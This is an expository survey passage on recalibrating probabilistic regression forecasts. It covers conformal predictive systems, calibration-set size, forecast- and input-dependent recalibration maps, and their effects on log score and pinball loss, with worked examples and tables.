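Conformal predictive systems keep the uncertainty about the steps visible. Vovk, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonparametric predictive distributions based on conformal prediction*, proposed them a year before the paper by Kuleshov and colleagues. Instead of one CDF, such a system gives a lower and an upper limit for the probability of an outcome of at most y. If m of the N calibration scores are below the score at y, and none is equal to it, the limits are

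m/(N + 1) and (m + 1)/(N + 1).

With PIT values as scores, the lower limit is Dheur and Ben Taieb's map applied to the forecast. In the sales example, the forecast median is 100 units and five of the ten past PIT values are below 0.5, so the probability that the shop sells at most 100 units lies between 5/11 and 6/11. Picking a random position in the band and using it for every y gives exactly uniform PIT values. Without any inputs, the method reduces to an older rule by Arthur Dempster and Bruce Hill, under which the next observation is equally likely to fall in any of the N + 1 intervals formed by the N past observations. Meteorologists expect a flat rank histogram for the same reason.

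Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, explain why such a band must contain a calibrated forecast. They start from any method whose forecasts are calibrated on the data used to fit it. Recalibration by counting is such a method, since it makes the calibration set's PIT values uniform by construction. If the new case were added to the data with its true outcome before fitting, the forecasts would be calibrated over all N + 1 cases. Exchangeability makes the new case equally likely to be any of them, so its forecast would be calibrated too.

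Because the new outcome is unknown, the forecaster repeats the fit for every possible value and takes the lowest and highest CDF values at each y. The calibrated forecast lies somewhere in the band between them, so the guarantee is useful only if the band is thin. Adding one PIT value moves the counting map by at most 1/(N + 1), so with 1,000 cases the band is about 0.1 percentage points thick. A flexible model trained on the same cases may change its forecast a great deal when a single outcome changes, which gives a thick band and is the same sensitivity that weakens in-sample fitting.

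The theorem also covers stricter kinds of calibration. If a method sorts cases into groups and uses the past outcomes in the new case's group as its forecast, the band contains an auto-calibrated forecast. But the band's thickness then depends on the size of the group. With 1,000 cases in 20 equal groups, it is 1/51, or about 2 percentage points.

### Avoiding the split

A separate calibration set leaves fewer cases for training. The main method in the 2017 paper, the Least Squares Prediction Machine, avoids this for linear regression. For each candidate outcome y, it adds the new case with that outcome to the data, refits the regression on all N + 1 cases, and ranks the new case's error among the others. Overfitting does not invalidate the ranking, because it shrinks the new case's error along with the rest.

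The new case can pull the fit toward itself, and its leverage, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly. The average leverage in the earlier regression with 500 coefficients is one half. If the new case's leverage is 0.5 or more, the ranks of the plain errors may fall as y rises, in which case the result is not a valid CDF. Dividing each error by √(1 − leverage) always prevents this. *Residual Distribution Predictive Systems* (2025) notes that the problem mostly affects methods that refit the model, because with a separate calibration set, any score that increases with y gives a valid distribution. Least squares has a formula that avoids the repeated refitting, but a neural network would need retraining for every candidate outcome.

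K-fold fitting, which Kuleshov and colleagues recommend when data are scarce, is a compromise that takes less computation. The forecaster fits K models, each on all but one part of the data, and uses each model to compute the PIT values for the part it left out, so every case serves for both fitting and calibration. But the calibration values come from K different models, while the new forecast comes from a combination of them or from another model trained on all the data. The new PIT value does not arise in the same way as the others, so the rank argument does not apply. *Computationally efficient versions of conformal predictive distributions* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2019) compares a K-fold version with one that uses a separate calibration set. It reports that the K-fold version makes better use of the data but is calibrated only empirically, whereas the version with a separate set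 has a calibration guarantee.

Averaging the K models, as Kuleshov and colleagues advise, creates another problem, because an average of calibrated forecasts that differ is too wide. The effect should be small, since the models share most of their training data.

For a dataset of 1,000 cases, the options compare as follows.

| Method | Cases that train each model | PIT values or errors for the map | Models to train | Guaranteed average coverage |
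|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data used twice | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | No |
| Separate set of 20% | 800 | 200 | 1 | Yes, within 0.5 points |
| Ten folds | 900 | 1,000 | 10 | No, but usually close |
| Refit with the new case | 1,001 | 1,000 | One per candidate outcome, unless a formula exists | Yes, within 0.1 points |

Forecasters who predict the same quantity repeatedly often need none of these methods. Like Keiller and Littlewood, they can record their forecasts before the outcomes are known, and each new outcome then adds a held-out PIT value.

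### Coverage with a single calibration set

The coverage k/(N + 1) is an average over new cases and over the calibration sets that the forecaster might have drawn. The coverage from any one set can be higher or lower. The true coverage of the corrected quantile is R(Z₍ₖ₎), where R is the true recalibration map. If the cases are independent, R turns each calibration PIT value into a uniform draw, so R(Z₍ₖ₎) is the k-th smallest of N uniform draws. It follows a beta distribution with parameters k and N + 1 − k, whose standard deviation is close to √(α(1 − α)/N).

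The empirical CDF stays within about 1.36/√N of the true map at all levels at once with 95% probability, a wider margin than for any single level. Valentin gives the same margin for testing whether a forecaster is calibrated.

| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage at the 90% level | 95% band for the whole map | Highest level that the data can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 points | ±0.30 | 95.2% |
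| 100 | 3 points | ±0.14 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 1 point | ±0.04 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | ±0.01 | 99.99% |

With 100 cases, about one calibration set in 18 gives a "90%" quantile whose true coverage is below 85%. A calibration set of only 20 cases is realistic, since the smallest dataset in Dheur and Ben Taieb's 2023 study has 135 examples, which left about 20 for calibration.

Recalibration can make a nearly calibrated model worse if it uses too few cases. Suppose that the model's 90% quantile really covers 88% of outcomes. Recalibration on N cases replaces this fixed error of 2 points with a random one whose standard deviation is 0.3/√N. The expected squared error falls only if N is greater than 0.09/0.02² = 225. For a model that is off by 1 point, the threshold is 900 cases. This is consistent with Chan's results on the BAe record, where nine nearly calibrated models all became slightly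 worse after recalibration with at most 112 past predictions.

A larger calibration sample reduces the random error, but no finite sample gives finite quantiles at every level. Above level N/(N + 1), the rank k is N + 1, and no calibration value has that rank, so the conformal rule sets the quantile to infinity. A finite 99% quantile needs at least 99 cases, and a finite 99.9% quantile needs at least 999.

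The joined-up map does give finite values there, because it draws a straight line from the largest past PIT value to the end of the range. This keeps the shape of the model's tail and only rescales its probability. In the sales example, the corrected 99% quantile is 130.6 units. It depends on a single past day, when the PIT value was 0.99, and on the assumption that sales follow a normal distribution beyond that point. A model with a heavier tail and the same ten PIT values would give a larger quantile, and the calibration data would not be enough to tell which was right.

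## Maps that depend on the forecast or the input, 2019–2026

A separate calibration set guarantees the right coverage on average over all cases, but coverage can still be far off for some groups. Suppose a hospital forecasts how long each patient will stay. Its 90% intervals contain 99% of outcomes for younger patients and 81% for older ones, and the two groups are equally large. Overall coverage is 90%, so a map fitted to all patients leaves the 90% intervals unchanged. Older patients' stays still fall outside their intervals 19% of the time, almost twice the intended 10%.

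A correction can treat the two groups differently only if it depends on something that distinguishes them. If the hospital's model issues wider forecasts for older patients, the forecast may be enough to tell the groups apart. If both groups receive similar forecasts, the correction has to use the patient's age. Since 2019 researchers have developed maps of both kinds.

### Widths that have nothing to do with the errors

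Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* that a forecast can have correct average coverage even when its width is pure noise. In their example, the outcome Y always follows N(0,1). The forecaster draws z from N(0,1), independently of Y, and issues a Cauchy distribution (bell-shaped with very heavy tails) centered on 0, with its width set by the scale |z|.

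The PIT values are nevertheless exactly uniform. Each is C(Y/|z|), where C is the standard Cauchy CDF. Y/|z| has a standard Cauchy distribution because Y and z are independent standard normal variables, and by symmetry taking the absolute value of z doesn't change the distribution of the ratio. When |z| is 0.1, the 90% interval is ±0.63 and contains only 47% of outcomes, while at |z| = 1 it is ±6.3 and contains practically all of them. Over all draws of z, coverage is 90%.

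The recalibration map for these forecasts is R(p) = p, so it changes nothing. A proper score does reveal the problem, because the forecaster's expected log score is 1.90, compared with 1.42 for someone who always issues N(0,1).

Levi and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation. They trained a network on 50,000 cases whose true standard deviations ranged from 0.1 to 1, and gave each prediction a random standard deviation between 1 and 10. They applied the method of Kuleshov and colleagues using 6,000 other cases. Nominal and empirical coverage matched almost perfectly, although the stated widths were still unrelated to the errors.

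Their alternative definition compares stated and actual errors among cases with the same stated uncertainty:

E[(Y − μ(x))² | σ(x) = σ] = σ² for every σ,

where μ(x) and σ(x) are the forecast mean and standard deviation. To check it, they sort the cases by σ(x) and divide them into N equal bins. In each bin they compute the root of the mean forecast variance (RMV) and the root mean squared error (RMSE). The expected normalized calibration error is the average relative gap:

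ENCE = (1/N) Σⱼ |RMV(j) − RMSE(j)| / RMV(j).

A forecaster who gives every case the same standard deviation can reach an ENCE of zero, so Levi and colleagues also report how much the standard deviations vary. The definition can also miss errors in the mean, because they can cancel. The forecaster who overreacts to the day's information satisfies the definition exactly when issuing N(m,1) for outcomes that follow N(0.8m, 0.96).

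For the correction, they multiply every forecast's standard deviation by one number s, chosen to give the best log score on a calibration set. For normal forecasts the solution is

s² = average of ((yᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)².

Multiplying the standard deviation of every Gaussian forecast by s also amounts to applying a recalibration map, R(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/s), with a single parameter. Like any map that is the same for all forecasts, it cannot correct forecast widths that vary at random, and in the simulation the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) stayed high after scaling.

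The two corrections performed about equally well on a real task. Levi and colleagues trained a network to locate objects in photographs and forecast a normal distribution for each object's position and size. They fitted the corrections on about 6,000 road scenes from KITTI, a driving benchmark, and tested them on 1,500 others containing 37,000 objects. The scaling factors were between 1.1 and 1.2. The table gives the ENCE, where lower is better.

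| Forecast quantity | Uncorrected | One scaling factor | 2018 isotonic map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.2% |

Levi and colleagues conclude that the 2018 definition of calibration is flawed but that the algorithm derived from it still works well. The network's uncertainties were informative before either correction, since its errors grew with its predicted standard deviations. Both maps preserved that relationship.

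### A different map for each forecast

*Distribution Calibration for Regression* (Song, Diethe and colleagues, 2019) aims for auto-calibration, which it calls distribution calibration. This requires that, among all cases given the same predictive distribution, outcomes follow that distribution, so the map has to change with the forecast.

Song and colleagues split the expected log score into two parts. The first is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each forecast and the true distribution of outcomes among cases with that forecast. A map that depends on the forecast can remove all of this divergence, whereas a single map can remove only the part common to all forecasts. The second part depends only on how well the forecasts separate the cases, and no correction of the forecast can reduce it.

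In the earlier example, where the forecasts are too wide on calm days and too narrow on stormy ones, the best single map improves the expected log score by about 0.08, while separate maps for the two forecasts improve it by 0.27.

Song and colleagues use a family of maps with three parameters, taken from a method for classifiers called beta calibration:

R(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + e⁻ᶜ(1 − p)ᵇ).

If a = b = 1 and c = 0, the map is the identity. A positive c moves the forecast toward lower values, and a negative c toward higher ones. Values of a and b above 1 narrow the forecast, and those below 1 widen it. Unequal a and b make it skewed.

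These parameters can correct the overreacting forecaster, which a single map cannot do because it has to use the same c every day. When m is 2, about 66% of outcomes fall below the forecast median, so c should be about 0.65 if a and b are 1. When m is −2, it should be about −0.65.

A model rarely issues the same mean and standard deviation twice, so each forecast usually has only one outcome. Song and colleagues therefore assume that similar forecasts need similar corrections. They model a, b and c as smooth functions of the forecast mean and standard deviation with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby inputs have correlated outputs. To keep the computation manageable, they summarize the data with 8 to 64 artificial points, whose locations the method also learns. Without data, the model stays close to the identity map.

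The first test used 360 simulated points, half scattered around the line y = 0.5x and half around y = 0. A linear regression runs between the two groups, so its predictive distribution has a single peak where few outcomes occur. Its average coverage was already nearly right, so isotonic recalibration hardly changed the distribution, while the new method recovered the two peaks.

Further experiments on six standard datasets compare the forecast-dependent map, which uses 32 artificial points, with the 2018 isotonic map. The table gives log scores for a linear regression and for a neural network with dropout.

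| Dataset | Cases | Linear: uncorrected | Linear: single map | Linear: forecast-dependent | Network: uncorrected | Network: single map | Network: forecast-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 442 | 5.37 | 5.78 | 5.39 | 7.30 | 6.08 | 5.42 |
| Boston | 506 | 3.04 | 3.20 | 2.85 | 2.78 | 2.86 | 2.72 |
| Forest Fire | 517 | 1.94 | 2.22 | 3.29 | 7.49 | 16.71 | 1.64 |
| Strength | 1,030 | 3.76 | 4.27 | 3.73 | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.16 |
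| Airfoil | 1,503 | 2.99 | 3.14 | 2.92 | 5.96 | 5.04 | 3.77 |
| Energy | 19,735 | 5.94 | 5.37 | 5.44 | 18.09 | 7.10 | 5.22 |

The forecast-dependent map improved the network's log score on all six datasets and the linear regression's on four. But the log score exaggerates its advantage over the isotonic map, because the isotonic map's corrected densities have the same spikes that troubled Chan in the 1980s. By pinball loss, which does not depend on the density, the two corrected networks were within 5% of each other on every dataset except Airfoil, where the forecast-dependent map's loss was about a quarter of the isotonic map's. The uncorrected network was very poor there, and the forecast-dependent map also repaired its point forecasts.

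Song and colleagues fitted the models and the maps on the same data, a risky choice for flexible models.

### Learning the outcome's distribution from the forecast

Song and colleagues' method requires normal forecasts and an elaborate approximation to fit the Gaussian process. Kuleshov and Deshpande replaced it with a small neural network. They point out that recalibration to the stricter standard is a density estimation problem, in which the recalibrator has to learn the distribution of Y given the forecast. Estimating a distribution from hundreds of inputs is hard, but a few numbers can summarize a forecast. The procedure has three steps:

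1. Describe each forecast in the calibration set by its quantiles at levels 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.
2. Train a network with two hidden layers of 20 units. Its inputs are these nine numbers and a level τ, and its output is the corrected quantile at level τ.
3. Fit it by minimizing the pinball loss at randomly drawn levels.

The network predicts the outcome's quantile directly instead of changing a probability level, so the method works for any forecast with quantiles, including one given as a set of samples.

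Kuleshov and Deshpande also prove that good density estimation implies calibration. The expected loss of the corrected forecasts is the sum of a calibration error, a loss of information and the loss of the best possible recalibrator. None of these terms is negative for the usual scores, so if the expected loss exceeds the best recalibrator's loss by at most δ, the calibration error is also at most δ. Under the same condition, the corrected forecasts can be worse than the original ones by at most δ. The proof assumes that the network comes close to the best recalibrator, so the guarantee depends on having a large enough calibration set.

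In their experiments, that set had at most 500 cases. The table shows the pinball loss for six of their 24 combinations of model and dataset.

| Model and dataset | Uncorrected | 2018 isotonic map | Song and colleagues | Density estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, mpg | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Linear regression, yacht | 2.43 | 2.37 | 1.27 | 0.35 |
| Linear regression, bank | 17.4 | 16.6 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
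| Bayesian network, cpu | 35.5 | 28.6 | 31.8 | 31.3 |
| Deep ensemble, mpg | 3.55 | 5.20 | 3.93 | 3.53 |
| Deep ensemble, bank | 21.2 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 19.1 |

The gains vary widely. On the yacht data, the mean absolute error also fell, from 6.17 to 0.90, probably because the recalibrator learned a curved relationship that a linear regression cannot represent. On the mpg data, linear regression was already adequate, so there was little to gain. The isotonic map made the ensemble worse on mpg and the new method did not, but the simpler map did better on the cpu data with a Bayesian network.

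A method that uses only the forecast gives the same correction to all cases with the same forecast. It cannot help the hospital if younger and older patients receive identical distributions. It also cannot help a forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, because that distribution is already auto-calibrated.

### The exact correction for each input

A map that also depends on the input x can, in principle, recover the true distribution for every case. Let F̂(y | x) be the model's CDF, F(y | x) the true one, and G(p | x) the CDF of the PIT values among cases with input x:

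G(p | x) = P(F̂(Y | x) ≤ p | X = x).

If F̂ is continuous and strictly increasing in y, the outcome is at most y exactly when its PIT value is at most F̂(y | x). Therefore

F(y | x) = P(Y ≤ y | X = x) = G(F̂(y | x) | x).

The recalibration map R is the average of G(p | x) over all inputs. If the hospital's misses fall equally above and below its intervals, G(0.95 | x) is 0.995 for younger patients and 0.905 for older ones. The average is 0.95, so a single map makes no correction.

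The formula does not remove the difficulty, because G is as unknown as F. But if the original model is good, G(p | x) is close to p everywhere, so only small departures from p have to be learned from the calibration data.

### Borrowing PIT values from similar cases

The simplest estimate of G(p | x) uses the PIT values of calibration cases with inputs close to x. *Model-Free Local Recalibration of Neural Networks* (Torres, Nott and colleagues, 2024) measures closeness in a layer of the network. A hidden layer turns a long list of inputs into a shorter list of numbers useful for the network's predictions. Cases close together in that layer may need similar corrections, even if their raw inputs have too many dimensions to compare usefully.

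For each new case, the method finds the k nearest calibration cases and gives closer ones more weight. For each neighbor's PIT value pᵢ, it computes the new forecast's quantile at that level, F̂⁻¹(pᵢ | x). The k results form a weighted sample from the corrected forecast. For instance, if most neighbors had PIT values above 0.8, most of the sample lies in the upper fifth of the original distribution. If all calibration cases are neighbors with equal weights, the method reduces to a single map for all cases.

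Torres and colleagues tested local recalibration on 100,000 simulated cases with one input x between 2 and 20. The outcome had mean 10 + 5x² and standard deviation 30x, but the model was a straight line with constant variance. They held out 10,000 cases and recalibrated each forecast with the nearest 1,000.

| Forecast | Squared error of the mean | Divergence from the true distribution | Coverage of 95% intervals |
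|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 14,546 | 0.846 | 93.8% |
| With a single map | 14,763 | 0.735 | 94.7% |
| With a local map | 304 | 0.110 | 95.0% |

Coverage was close to 95% in all three cases, so it barely reflects the differences between them. The single map made the mean slightly worse. The example favors the local method because the model is bad, data are plentiful and there is only one input.

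A harder test was a simulation with 20 inputs, ten of them irrelevant. Local recalibration usually improved the predictions, most for a small network with plenty of data. The choice of layer made little difference to accuracy, so the results do not support the argument for hidden layers in particular. Predicting the outcome directly, by averaging the outcomes of the same neighbors, did worse than correcting a network.

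Using fewer neighbors increases the random error in coverage, as with any small calibration set, but using more may bring in cases that need a different correction. Searching for neighbors also slows down every forecast.

### Regressing PIT values on the input

Dey, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Conditionally Calibrated Predictive Distributions by Probability-Probability Map*, fit one function for all inputs. Their method, Cal-PIT, which they later renamed LADaR, turns the estimation of G into an ordinary prediction problem:

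1. For each calibration case, draw several random levels γ between 0 and 1.
2. For each level, record a 1 if the case's PIT value is at most γ, and a 0 otherwise.
3. Train a model to predict these zeros and ones from x and γ, with the constraint that its output never decreases as γ rises.

A case with a PIT value of 0.12 and random levels 0.05, 0.4 and 0.8 contributes the labels 0, 1 and 1. The trained model's output estimates G(γ | x), the probability that the PIT value is at most γ given input x, because this probability equals the average label at that input and level. Drawing several levels per case provides labels at more levels but does not add independent cases.

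The forecaster can plot this function for a single input and read it like an ordinary PIT plot to see whether forecasts for similar cases are too narrow or too high. Applying the function to the forecast CDF gives the correction. Dey and colleagues show that if the true density is nowhere more than B times the forecast density, the mean squared error of the corrected CDF is at most B times that of the estimated G. The condition excludes forecasts that give almost no probability to outcomes that do occur, since no map can add probability where the forecast has none.

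A simulation with two inputs compared Cal-PIT with other methods, including the conformal method of Chernozhukov and colleagues, which used PIT values from the same model. Half of the data was used to train the model and the other half for calibration. The coverage of 90% prediction sets was then measured at many points across the input space. All methods improved with more data, but only Cal-PIT consistently reached 90% coverage across that space, starting at a total of 2,000 cases.

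The main application was estimating the distances to galaxies. Astronomers measure a galaxy's redshift, which indicates its distance, by splitting its light into a spectrum. This takes too long for very large surveys, so they estimate redshift from images instead. A nearby galaxy and a distant one can look alike in images, so the correct forecast may have two peaks.

Dey and colleagues started from a forecast called trainZ, which gives every galaxy the same distribution, that of the redshifts of all galaxies in the sample. Its PIT values are almost uniform, so a single map would barely change it. They fitted Cal-PIT on about 44,000 galaxies and compared the recalibrated forecast with 12 methods from an earlier competition. The score estimates the squared distance between the forecast and true densities, up to a constant, so lower is better. It fell from −0.83 for trainZ to −10.71 after recalibration,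 slightly below the best competitor's −10.60.

In this case the original forecast contained no information about individual galaxies, so the map had to learn all of it from the recalibration data, which amounted to training a new model. Success therefore required tens of thousands of cases, the same number that the competing methods had for ordinary training.

### Two parameters for rare events

Few forecasters have that much data, especially about extreme outcomes. To estimate the probability of a rare event for one kind of case, a fully flexible method needs similar calibration cases in which the event occurred. Its relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of those cases. With 240 similar cases and an event of probability 1%, we expect the event in about 2.4 of them, so the relative error is about 65%.

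Cucuzzella, Izbicki and Lee (2026), in *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps*, reduce this demand by fixing the shape of the map. They use the Kumaraswamy distribution, which resembles the beta distribution but has a simpler CDF:

G(p | x) = 1 − (1 − pᵃ)ᵇ, where a and b depend on x.

If both parameters are 1, the map is the identity. Only two numbers vary with the input, so every nearby PIT value helps to estimate them, including those in the middle of the range. The fitted curve then determines the correction in the tails. If the true map has a shape other than the assumed one, some error remains however much data the forecaster collects. The method relies most on the assumed curve in the far tail, where the data provide the least evidence about whether the curve is right.

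The synthetic test used calibration sets of 25 to 100 cases. The two-parameter map had a smaller error than a flexible map, particularly in the upper tail, and its advantage was greatest with the smallest sets.

Cucuzzella and colleagues then corrected the US National Hurricane Center's 24-hour forecasts of storm intensity. The original forecast of the error was a normal distribution with the same standard deviation for all storms, based on ten years of past errors. The map depended on 14 measurements, such as humidity and wind shear, at three times over the preceding 12 hours. The researchers fitted it on 2,395 sequences from 171 Atlantic storms between 2000 and 2015 and tested it on 1,274 sequences from 95 later storms. The table gives the root mean squared error of the corrected mean, in knots.

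| Test cases | Original forecast | Flexible map | Two-parameter map |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.11 | 12.96 | 12.05 |
| Tropical storms | 9.72 | 10.87 | 9.72 |
| Hurricanes of categories 3–5 | 13.82 | 14.63 | 13.66 |
| Rapid intensification | 19.74 | 19.89 | 19.26 |

The flexible map made the forecasts worse in every group, by 7% overall. The two-parameter map barely changed the typical error and improved the CRPS by 1%, from 6.72 to 6.65. A version of the CRPS that counts only the region above the 95th percentile of the errors improved more, from 0.28 to 0.23. The reported comparison leaves out a map shared by all storms, so it does not show how much of this gain came from the weather measurements. With 95 test storms and no standard errors, the small overall improvement could be due to chance.

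Cucuzzella and colleagues warn that a map that uses inputs may also make a good forecast worse when it lacks a measurement the original forecast relied on.

### What no method can guarantee

All of these methods assume that similar cases need similar corrections. Some such assumption is unavoidable when an input, such as temperature, can take any value, because a forecaster almost never sees the same input twice and so has no direct evidence about the distribution at a new value.

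*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Foygel Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) builds on an earlier impossibility theorem. Under that theorem, if the inputs are continuous, any method that guarantees 90% coverage at every input, whatever the true distribution, produces intervals with infinite expected length. This holds even when the data come from a simple distribution, because the method must also protect against all others that would produce similar data.

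Foygel Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker goal, coverage of at least 1 − α within every group that contains at least a share δ of all cases. A crude way to achieve this is to raise overall coverage to 1 − αδ. The total share of misses is then αδ, so even if they all fall in one group of size δ, that group's miss rate is αδ/δ = α. They prove that no method with this guarantee can do substantially better for continuous inputs.

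A forecaster needs 99% coverage overall to guarantee 90% coverage in every group with at least a tenth of the cases. If the errors are normal with constant variance, this widens the intervals from ±1.64 to ±2.58 standard deviations. Extending the guarantee to groups as small as 1% of cases widens them to ±3.29, twice the original width.

The guarantee is much easier to get if the forecaster chooses a few groups in advance. The hospital can fit one map for younger patients and another for older ones. The rank argument then applies within each group, so each group's forecasts have the right average coverage.

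Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, found another way around the limit, by adding chance to the forecast. A simple construction shows the idea. Take a point prediction m, draw U uniformly between 0 and 1, and issue a normal distribution with standard deviation s whose quantile at level U is m. If the outcome differs from m by e, the PIT value is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(U) + e/s).

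If the prediction is exact, the PIT value equals U, which is uniform. If the error e is small compared with s, the PIT value is still nearly uniform over the random draws for that individual case, not only on average over many cases. With an error of 1, the outcome falls below the forecast median 46% of the time when s is 10, but only 16% of the time when s is 1. However, a large s may make the forecast useless by widening it and moving its center far at random. Zhao and colleagues therefore train their models to balance individual calibration against sharpness.

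### How many cases a richer map needs

The benefit of a richer map depends on how much the required correction varies between cases. The earlier calculation of when recalibration reduces the expected squared error in coverage applies within each group. About 11 cases per group are enough if the coverage error is 9 points, as in both halves of the hospital's patients, but each group needs more than 225 if the error is 2 points.

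The number of groups grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each of three inputs into five ranges gives 125 groups, and correcting errors of 2 points in all of them takes more than 28,000 cases.

Smooth maps avoid hard boundaries, but the number of cases they need also grows with the number of inputs. Cucuzzella and colleagues give the standard rate at which the error of such estimates shrinks, N^(−β/(2β + d)), where N is the number of cases, d is the number of inputs, and β measures how smoothly the parameters vary with the inputs. If β is 1, halving the error takes 16 times as many cases with two inputs and 4,096 times as many with ten. The inputs often vary together, which lowers the effective d. A map that depends only on the forecast's mean and standard deviation has a d of 2, which is the main practical argument for conditioning on the forecast even though the input contains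 more information.

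## Effects on forecast scores, and calibration during training, 2020–2024

Maps that depend on the forecast or the input need a lot of data, so a single map for all cases is often the only realistic choice. It corrects average coverage but does not always make the forecasts more accurate. Applying the exact map never worsens the expected log score, but it can worsen the expected pinball loss and CRPS.

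### Why the exact map cannot harm the log score

The corrected forecast has the density f(y)·r(F(y)), where f is the original density and r is the slope of the map R. Taking minus the logarithm gives the effect on a single case:

corrected log score = original log score − log r(Z).

The score improves when r(Z) is above 1 and worsens when it is below 1. Since r is also the density of the PIT values, the average improvement is

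E[log r(Z)] = ∫₀¹ r(p) log r(p) dp,

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the PIT distribution from uniform. Jensen's inequality shows that it cannot be negative. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so if r is positive everywhere,

E[log(1/r(Z))] ≤ log E[1/r(Z)] = log ∫₀¹ r(p)/r(p) dp = log 1 = 0.

The improvement is the negative of the left-hand side. In the first worked example, where the forecast is N(0,1) and outcomes follow N(0,1.5²), the integral equals ½(1.5² − 1 − ln 1.5²) = 0.22.

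*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (2021) shows that the same gain equals the negative entropy of the PIT density. A forecaster can therefore estimate the gain from past PIT values before recalibrating any forecasts, provided that future PIT values have the same distribution.

A fitted map is never exact. Let m be its slope. The same steps, which Wu and Griffin set out, give

average improvement = KL(r ‖ uniform) − KL(r ‖ m),

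where KL(a ‖ b) is the divergence of a from b. The first term is the most that any map could gain, and the second is the price of errors in the fitted one. If the forecasts are already calibrated, the first term is zero, and every fitted map other than the identity makes the expected score worse.

Using an estimated map instead of the true one worsens the expected log score by an amount that depends on the kind of map. For a map with two fitted parameters, the loss is about 1/N with N calibration cases, or about 0.01 with 100 cases, if the true map belongs to its family. For Keiller and Littlewood's joined-up map, the loss is about 0.42 however many cases there are. In the worked example, that map would worsen the expected log score from 2.04 to about 2.24, even with so many cases that its coverage is almost perfect. For normal forecasts that are too narrow, it improves the log score only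 if the true standard deviation is more than about 1.7 times the forecast one.

### Why the exact map can harm the pinball loss

Suppose a forecaster wants a better quantile at level τ and may only relabel the existing ones. The forecaster picks a level t and issues each forecast's own quantile at that level, q(t). Let c(t) be the true probability that the outcome falls below q(t), and q′(t) the rate at which the quantile moves as t rises. In a single case, the expected pinball loss changes at the rate

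(c(t) − τ) · q′(t).

The pinball loss is therefore lowest at the level where the average of (c(t) − τ)·q′(t) over all cases is zero, whereas the recalibration map chooses the level where the average of c(t) − τ is zero. The map weights all cases equally, but the loss gives more weight to cases whose quantile changes quickly with the level. For normal forecasts, q′(t) is proportional to the standard deviation, so a forecast ten times as wide gets ten times the weight in the loss.

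The two levels agree if all forecasts have the same width, but they can differ when the widths vary, as in this example with two equally large groups of cases. In the narrow group, the forecast is N(0,1) and the true distribution is N(0,2²). In the wide group, the forecast is N(0,10²), which is correct. The table shows three choices for the 90% quantile.

| Choice | Original level used | Coverage, narrow group | Coverage, wide group | Average coverage | Pinball loss |
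|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90.0% | 73.9% | 90.0% | 82.0% | 1.099 |
| Recalibration map | 97.1% | 82.9% | 97.1% | 90.0% | 1.191 |
| Lowest pinball loss | 91.5% | 75.3% | 91.5% | 83.4% | 1.096 |

The map raises average coverage to exactly 90% but increases the pinball loss by 8%. It moves the narrow group's quantile from 1.28 to 1.90, which helps a little, and the wide group's from 12.8, which was correct, to 19.0. The CRPS rises from 3.43 to 3.51.

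The log score still improves, by 0.31 on average. The correction to a case's log score depends only on its PIT value, not on the width of the forecast. The narrow group gains 0.74 and the wide group loses 0.11, so the guarantee holds only for the average over all cases.

*Colorful Pinball* (2025) aims to make coverage accurate for each input, so it weights each case's pinball loss by a density that is high where outcomes vary little. In such cases, a small error in the quantile can cut coverage from 95% to 80% while hardly affecting the ordinary pinball loss.

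The pinball loss matters most directly when it measures a real cost. If a shop loses nine times as much on each unit it is short as on each unit left over, its expected cost is lowest when it stocks the 90% quantile of demand, and that cost is proportional to the pinball loss. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (2023) argues that calibration on average can be substantially suboptimal for such decisions. In its example, the outcome is uniform between 0 and an input x, which is itself uniform between 0 and 1. The forecast 90% quantile covers every outcome when x is at most 0.9 and none when x is larger, so average coverage is exactly 90% and a recalibration map would change nothing. If the forecast quantile is x when x is at most 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the pinball loss is 0.063, nearly three times the 0.0225 of the true quantiles.

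Tests on real data suggest that recalibration can worsen the pinball loss but usually does not. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung, Char and colleagues, 2020) applied the 2018 map to networks on eight UCI datasets. The map reduced the average gap between nominal and empirical coverage on all eight. The pinball loss fell on six and did not change on two, although the 95% intervals widened on six. The coverage of central intervals became less accurate on six datasets, probably because of errors in estimating the map, since an exact map would have corrected both ends of every interval. Calibration within groups of cases barely improved. Chung and colleagues conclude that the map helps a user who cares mainly about average calibration but is not a reliable way to approach the true distribution.

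Correcting average coverage can also expose hidden conditional errors. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) constructs a case with two equally common regimes whose forecasts have the same median. Outcomes fall below the median slightly too often on average, but far too often in one regime and far too rarely in the other. Grouping cases by their forecast median does not separate the regimes, so the measured conditional error is small. To correct the average, the map must replace the median with a quantile at another level, where the two forecasts differ. Grouping by the new median then separates the regimes, and the measured conditional error becomes almost as large as possible.

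### Penalizing miscalibration during training

Correcting a model's forecasts after training can reduce their accuracy, so one alternative is to train the model to be calibrated. Minimizing a proper score does not ensure calibration, because a model that cannot represent the true distribution may score best by giving up some calibration for sharper forecasts.

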